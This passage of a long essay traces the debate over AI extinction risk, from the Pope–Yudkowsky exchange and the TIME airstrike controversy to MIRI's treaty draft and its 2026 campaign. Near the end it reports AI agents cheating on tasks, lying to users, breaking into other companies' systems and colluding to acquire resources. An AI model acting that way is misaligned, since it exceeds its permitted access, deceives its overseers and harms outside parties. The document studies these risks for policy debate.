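Yudkowsky had also compared possible minds to a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replied that the minds developers can build occupy a small part of that space, and that training on human text brings them closer to people. He cited experiments in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks, and one in which they trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers in a network with nearly 30 million. These results suggest that similar training produces similar internal structure, but they don't show that the resulting goals would be similar to human ones.

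Yudkowsky doubted that the methods behind ChatGPT would lead to AGI, but thought researchers might find something that did with the money flowing into the field. Pope listed eleven cleverer approaches that researchers had already tried, such as networks that edit their own weights, and said most had not worked very well. He expected the successful ones to remain compatible with existing alignment techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He also denied that a system trained to predict text would come to want predictable text. He compared it to water, which runs downhill without wanting to and doesn't dig its lakebeds deeper in order to sink further.

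Pope's most effective objection was to Yudkowsky's confidence. On Bankless, Yudkowsky said that he must be wrong about something, but used his rocket comparison to argue that the mistake was unlikely to make the problem easier. Pope answered that Yudkowsky was the outside critic explaining why the rocket would fail, not the engineer building it. If the critic is wrong about rockets, the rocket's chances improve. Pope is right about errors in the arguments for doom, but errors in the developers' own plans still make matters worse.

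### Replies, and the optimists up to 2026

Yudkowsky first responded that the post was "kinda long" and asked Pope for its strongest point. He was surprised that anyone would answer an unrehearsed podcast for lay listeners instead of an item from "AGI Ruin". Pope said he had answered its point 16, on evolution, seven months earlier and had drawn less than a twentieth as many comments. As his strongest point, he offered his objection to Yudkowsky's claim that current AIs don't get smarter as they run. Yudkowsky said Pope had misread him and that he had meant only that GPT-4 learns nothing lasting from a single use. Pope accepted the correction but still disagreed. He argued that developers could make a model learn continuously if they wanted to, and that the researchers who had tried it had seen no great leap in ability.

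Other defenders addressed the arguments more directly. One argued that Pope had refuted his own version of the sharp left turn rather than Soares's. Another thought Pope and his allies were imagining much weaker optimisation than Yudkowsky was, so that their arguments applied to a chatbot that imitates people but not to a system trained hard to achieve results. A colleague of Yudkowsky's conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early, but he denied that this undermined their case, because a machine can understand what people want without having it as a goal.

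Pope's three levels weaken evolution as evidence that training goes wrong, but they can't show that it goes right in systems far more capable than today's. This limit matters most for his argument about security. Pope argued that alignment differs from computer security because no attacker is searching for flaws, so a technique that works 99% of the time is nearly a full solution. He granted that a bad enough failure would create such an attacker, so the disagreement is about how likely training is to produce one.

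Later critics focused on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offered parables and vague theory instead of evidence. The three have a stake in the answer because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will help to destroy the world. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* took a middle position. It accepted that an AI takeover is plausible, but argued that Yudkowsky's argument does not support a probability above 98% and that MIRI's overconfidence has made the whole issue less credible.

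Optimists also point to how well current models behave, and to the many failures that developers have survived and learned from. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* shares some of this optimism but urges caution. Its author basically trusts current models, but mostly because they could not seize power if they tried, and thinks a pleasant chatbot doesn't answer the worry that long training on extended tasks, together with self-reflection, will produce a system that pursues the wrong goals.

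Alex Turner, another researcher associated with shard theory, had commented on Pope's post before its publication. By 2026 he had left Google DeepMind, and in October he put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, as EconoTimes reported in *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026). He called the figure an intuitive judgment. He wanted the leading companies to slow their largest training runs while smaller laboratories and businesses continued theirs. Turner came from the side of the debate that doubted Yudkowsky's analogies and still considered the danger enormous, though his estimate was far below near-certainty.

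Yudkowsky had not changed his position by August 2026. In a debate that month with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, he said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026).

### What the TIME article demanded

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought the pause would be better than nothing and respected the people who signed, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He explained his reasons in an article TIME published on 29 March.

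Yudkowsky wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making a superhuman one safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half as long, so six months would not be enough. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, a plan he thought should make any sensible person panic. He also described a collective action problem in which many researchers expected a catastrophe but kept working because they believed others would go on if they quit.

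He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. He would have liked to exempt AIs trained only on problems in biology, not internet text, but was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters. He wanted governments to shut down all the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) on which companies train their most powerful models. They would then limit the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the limit over the years as algorithms became more efficient. Countries would immediately make agreements to keep the work from moving abroad, and governments would track every GPU sold.

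The last demands concerned enforcement. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium and be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Diplomats should state openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

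### The airstrike controversy

The next day, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy raised the article at the White House briefing. He quoted the prediction that everyone on Earth would die and asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed at his delivery and then described the administration's existing work on AI.

Some critics read the article as a call for violence, and others as a proposal to use nuclear weapons on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky answered the charge of violence on 30 March. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and that a treaty may need to be backed by sanctions or war. He said he had stated this openly so that opponents could argue the policy was not worth it. He distinguished this lawful force from private violence, such as shooting a city councillor over zoning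 rules, which he rejected even though he thought such rules were wrong.

On 31 March Yudkowsky responded to the interpretation that he had called for nuclear strikes. He had proposed destroying the datacenter by conventional means, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He thought the allies should announce their position well in advance, because a country that expected them to back down might build the datacenter and start a war nobody wanted. He argued that this reasoning would hold even if the allies were mistaken about the danger from AI.

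The article's wording supports him on both charges. He asked governments, not individuals, to act, and he wrote of running a risk of nuclear exchange, not of starting one. His distinction between lawful and unlawful force is less helpful in defending the proposal that caused the outcry, a strike on a country that never signed the treaty. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that such a strike would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

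The clarifications also don't answer people who object to risking war at all. If a datacenter is nearly certain to kill everyone, almost any risk of war is worth taking to stop it. With a figure like Pope's 5%, a government would have to consider how much danger one datacenter adds and how likely retaliation is. One commenter also complained that people were treating nuclear war as a way to reset the risk from AI, when somebody might still build it after the war.

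### What had changed since 2022

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky had mentioned a worldwide stop to hardware and software progress only as a passing exception, before moving on to the pivotal act. "Death With Dignity", with its scene of helpless managers at DeepMind, had treated the obstacle as mainly technical, not political. A commenter in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a discussion page kept by a pause advocate, later recalled little talk of regulation after "Death With Dignity".

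The TIME article called for tracking chips and closing large computing clusters to control hardware, and for a falling ceiling on the computing power used in training to offset progress in software. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved every year, the ceiling would have to fall to about a thousandth of its starting level in ten years, and to about a billionth in the thirty years that Yudkowsky thought safety might take. Long before then, it would cover more machines than any government could count. A halt on large training runs might slow research into more efficient algorithms, but it would have to slow it a great deal for the plan to last thirty years.

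Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger had not changed, and he still believed that one careful group could not save the world by holding back. But he now wanted a coalition of states to prevent others from building AGI, rather than a project with an aligned AI, as in 2022. He also changed his mind a little about the public. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the risk, often said that perhaps nobody should build AGI, and he wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope". Even so, in the addendum of 31 March he called the proposal a last resort that he did not think would be adopted, and repeated that he expected everyone to die.

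### Whether a pause would backfire

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023), Nora Belrose argued that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. She thought alignment research depends on experiments with capable models, and that without them it would enter a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy. She believed this had happened before, with ideas such as the evolution analogy and the expectation that AIs would rigidly maximise a single goal.

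Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, set out two further arguments from that month's debate. One is that when a temporary pause ends, progress may jump suddenly instead of continuing gradually, which leaves less chance to find faults in simpler systems first. The other is that if the United States pauses while China does not, or only the most careful companies comply, those that pause lose their lead for no benefit.

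Both arguments are stronger against the six-month letter than against Yudkowsky's plan, which has no end date and covers every country. They apply to his plan if it collapses or never becomes worldwide. Belrose considered a global pause highly unlikely. When a critic called a national pause a stop-gap until international regulation, Belrose replied that nobody could assume such regulation would follow, and asked whether a national pause would be worse than no pause if it didn't. She also opposed a global pause in itself, fearing that a government strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny.

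The best reply to Belrose's point about research is that people could keep experimenting with existing models. In 2023 they still understood little of what happened inside GPT-4, so they had plenty to study without a larger successor. Her objection still holds for problems that appear only in more capable systems, but those are the systems Yudkowsky thought might kill everyone. A reader of the guest-post version of her essay added that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who grants that AI carries such a risk can't put the burden of proof on those who want to stop. That reader thought the decisive question was whether other countries would join.

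## MIRI's campaign for an international halt, 2024 to 2026

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the TIME proposal, but the response to his article helped persuade MIRI to reorganise around the proposal. In January 2024 MIRI announced three objectives. The first was policy work towards an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. The second was communications, mainly to support the policy work. The third was to continue some research, probably at a lower priority than the other two.

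Malo Bourgon wrote the announcement. He had become chief executive in late 2023, after serving as chief operating officer, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, which later interviewed him. He gave two reasons why MIRI had turned from technical solutions to seeking an agreement between governments: "our hope in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined", and "the moderate success of our communications efforts has increased our hope in that direction".

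The first reason came partly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which made some staff think that developers might need few or no new ideas to build an AI able to destroy the world. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. The second reason came from the public. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Senator Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it considered every other plan even less likely to succeed.

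Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better suited to research than to public persuasion and should do technical work on matters such as safety standards. She also expected more from convincing laboratories and scientists than from regulation in the next one to three years. One reader objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem would stay unsolved. Another feared that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment then seemed to progress. A defender replied that people should trust MIRI less if that progress was real, and admitted that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected researchers to solve alignment in time.

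In May 2024 MIRI said more bluntly that its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, worldwide. After MIRI (2024) published its June newsletter, one reader asked how its agent foundations researchers would now make a living, and another answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. By December 2025, according to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, the institute had two teams, communications and governance. By then Yudkowsky and Soares, who already doubted their own programme, thought people should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to enhance human minds. A halt would have to last long enough for people to develop those enhancements.

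### Four scenarios

MIRI's Technical Governance Team had the job of working out what a halt would involve. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and listed about 400 research questions.

In their preferred scenario, countries first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, and later use it to halt frontier work, possibly for decades. In the second scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control development everywhere else. The third continues the present light regulation of private companies. In the fourth, countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Barnett and Scher rated the risks as follows.

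| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgment of two people who already favoured a halt. They also seem to describe a halt already in place, since "difficult to implement" is listed separately among its drawbacks. A government choosing a policy would have to multiply the benefit of a halt by the chance of achieving one. This objection is weaker against Barnett and Scher's case for the off switch, because even someone who doubts that a halt is needed may want governments to be able to impose one.

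They expected sabotage to keep the peace only while rivals could monitor and disrupt each other's projects. Both are fairly easy while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change.

### The draft agreement

In November 2025 the team published a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposed a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI and restrict research into better training methods.

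Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models. The main cap was already below the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

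Members would also have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips widely used for AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Within 120 days, each country would move its declared clusters into facilities open to inspection and register them with a new technical body. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

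Suppose a company owns three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. These 24 chips exceed the limit, so the company must keep them in a declared facility. It wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the run would take a little over three weeks at full speed, and perhaps seven weeks in practice. Because the run falls between the two thresholds, the company must first hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the computation needed. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing. The company may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can demand copies of the unfinished model or order a pause. The company could do a run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP without approval, although inspectors would still monitor its chips.

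Someone with exactly 16 H100s could stay outside the system. At full speed, those chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, but they would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on clusters therefore supports the limit on training, because a secret run on undeclared chips would be very slow unless its operators linked many small clusters, which the draft also prohibits.

The research restrictions would cover work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Countries could exempt safe, specialised uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues thought only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments would check on them through interviews and intelligence work, and would protect whistleblowers. An unfamiliar technique in a monitored training run would also be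 a sign that somebody had broken the rules.

Members would first respond to violators and countries outside the agreement with diplomacy, export controls on chips and sanctions. If those failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt their AI work. The language is milder than in the TIME article, but the principle is similar, since countries outside the agreement would be subject to it whether or not they consented. According to the commentary, chips gathered in known places are easier to disable.

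Scher and colleagues argued that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants and other hazards for far smaller risks. Their case doesn't depend on near-certain doom, so people who reject Yudkowsky's probability can still support the proposal. But those who think extinction is less likely also have more reason to consider a less demanding policy. Scher and colleagues concede in their draft that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough.

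### Would it work?

The most obvious difficulty was that neither the United States nor China wanted such a deal. Scher and colleagues agreed, and said the political will would come only if leaders understood the danger. They proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building and moving towards the full agreement in stages. They considered a pause by the United States alone a poor substitute, because a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else might catch up within a couple of years.

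MIRI modelled much of its proposed agreement on arms control treaties. Countries have accepted numerical limits and intrusive inspections before, and the 1922 naval treaty required its signatories to scrap warships. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By MIRI's reasoning, a single such failure with superintelligence would kill everyone, so an agreement on AI would have to work better than the nuclear one has.

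Better algorithms would weaken the caps, just as they would weaken the ceiling on computing power in the TIME article. The draft uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 current chips in about two and a half years, and ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, may have saved as much computation as two average years of progress. The authors therefore want to restrict research, although they say this is normally a bad idea. Their reasoning is sound, but enforcement would then depend on controlling ideas, which are neither scarce nor traceable like chips. They conceded that a new method needing little computation could defeat the agreement.

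Scher and colleagues also insisted that a halt must begin before anyone trains an AI that can automate much of AI research. Once such a system existed, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new ones, but the draft mostly covers training. The researchers questioned some people's hope that a short pause would be enough because AIs could do the alignment research. Early systems, they said, might not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones might not be safe enough to use.

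An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the technical body, and each country could veto the body's decisions. The body's director could tighten the caps immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. The veto would protect both countries from overreach by the technical body, but it would also let either one block a lower cap after an algorithmic breakthrough.

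Critics such as Belrose had feared that a body strong enough to enforce a halt could become a tyranny. Scher and colleagues replied that the present course was worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They added that shared control of the enforcement body and limits on its powers would reduce abuse. The comparison is an odd one for MIRI to make, since it supposes that a company aligns a superintelligence, which MIRI thinks very unlikely. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism would accept the risk of tyranny to avoid extinction, but other readers still need to know how the safeguards would restrain two governments that control the only enforcement body.

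### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its central claims about alignment had already appeared in "AGI Ruin". The book added a full story of how extinction might happen, an account of what survival would require and a demand for an immediate halt.

The book's thesis is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's. In 2022 Yudkowsky had also argued that somebody was bound to build it unless an aligned AI stopped them, but the book leaves room for governments to stop them instead. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a separate introduction by MIRI staff, makes the same change. The last of its five summary points is that a sufficiently aggressive policy can avert catastrophe.

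The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and *The New Yorker* put it on a list of the year's best books. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) collected endorsements, including one from Emma Sky, a senior fellow at Yale, who called the book essential reading. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, found it clearly written and compelling, according to *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement. Such praise shows that prominent people took the danger seriously, but not that they accepted the title's claim. Sky's summary, for example, was that misaligned AI "could" end civilisation.

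Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's Wikipedia article, Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual, while David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* thought it was clear and felt that people had a responsibility to read it. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk*, granted that it was up to date and accessible, and a critic of MIRI quoted that passage in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*.

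The three critics at Mechanize had said that nobody could falsify the book's story. They have a point about the main claim, because the only direct test is to build a superintelligence. The claims leading up to it are easier to check. Scher and colleagues cited evidence that developers had failed to stop their models from cheating on tasks, lying to users and giving harmful answers to cleverly worded requests, problems that should be easier to solve than aligning a superintelligence. They also named conditions for ending a halt, including years of success at solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work, which at least indicates what would change their minds. But nobody can determine from failures in current models whether the chance of extinction is 20% or 99%.

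### The campaign in 2026

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and finish the year with $10 million in reserve, before any new donations, according to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, its first in six years. At its median budget of $8 million for 2026, the reserve would last 15 months, short of its two-year target.

In June 2026 MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hoped that readers who came for those subjects would stay for the argument about extinction. Staff had published an article in *The Hill* asking the US government to lead a global halt, and Soares had joined a public debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who closed by supporting a treaty to ban superintelligence. The governance team had six papers accepted at a workshop. MIRI also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary that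 sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. Two MIRI staff members were interviewed for the film, but MIRI had no other part in making it.

A few American politicians took up the subject. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January. On 30 April Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a forum on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation, and said the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. He wanted countries to cooperate as they had over nuclear weapons.

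The larger surge of attention came from elsewhere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September over the risk of extinction, and heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). The book's anniversary came a week later, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, listed what had happened since publication. Anthropic had built a model that could hack at the level of a nation state. AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet and broken into other companies' systems, and groups of them had worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These events are evidence against the view that such behaviour was only theoretical. People also survived these failures and could study them, as Christiano had said would happen before AI became lethal.

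Later that autumn MIRI published a post on "meeting the moment" and a statement by Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed. In October it updated a memo collecting signs that China was willing to discuss AI governance. Accepting American inspectors in Chinese data centres would be a much bigger step, and no government had agreed to a halt by early December.

Companies and officials supported weaker measures. According to MIRI, Anthropic came out in June in favour of being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. This resembles MIRI's off switch, but it commits nobody to using it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote two essays on pacing the frontier, the second of which set out what legislation should include, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*. Under pacing, development continues. In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned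 a report on the risks and asked for an incident reporting system at its first meeting in October, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Neither measure would limit what companies may build.

People who wanted a halt also disagreed about what a single company should do in the meantime. Scott Alexander supported a global pause but opposed a campaign centred on getting laboratories to stop on their own and raise the alarm. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed a version meant to do less harm to a company. The company would stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume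 if its rivals did not follow. Alexander preferred that companies promise to pause if others do. Irving replied that such promises are not necessarily easier to obtain than a pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do.
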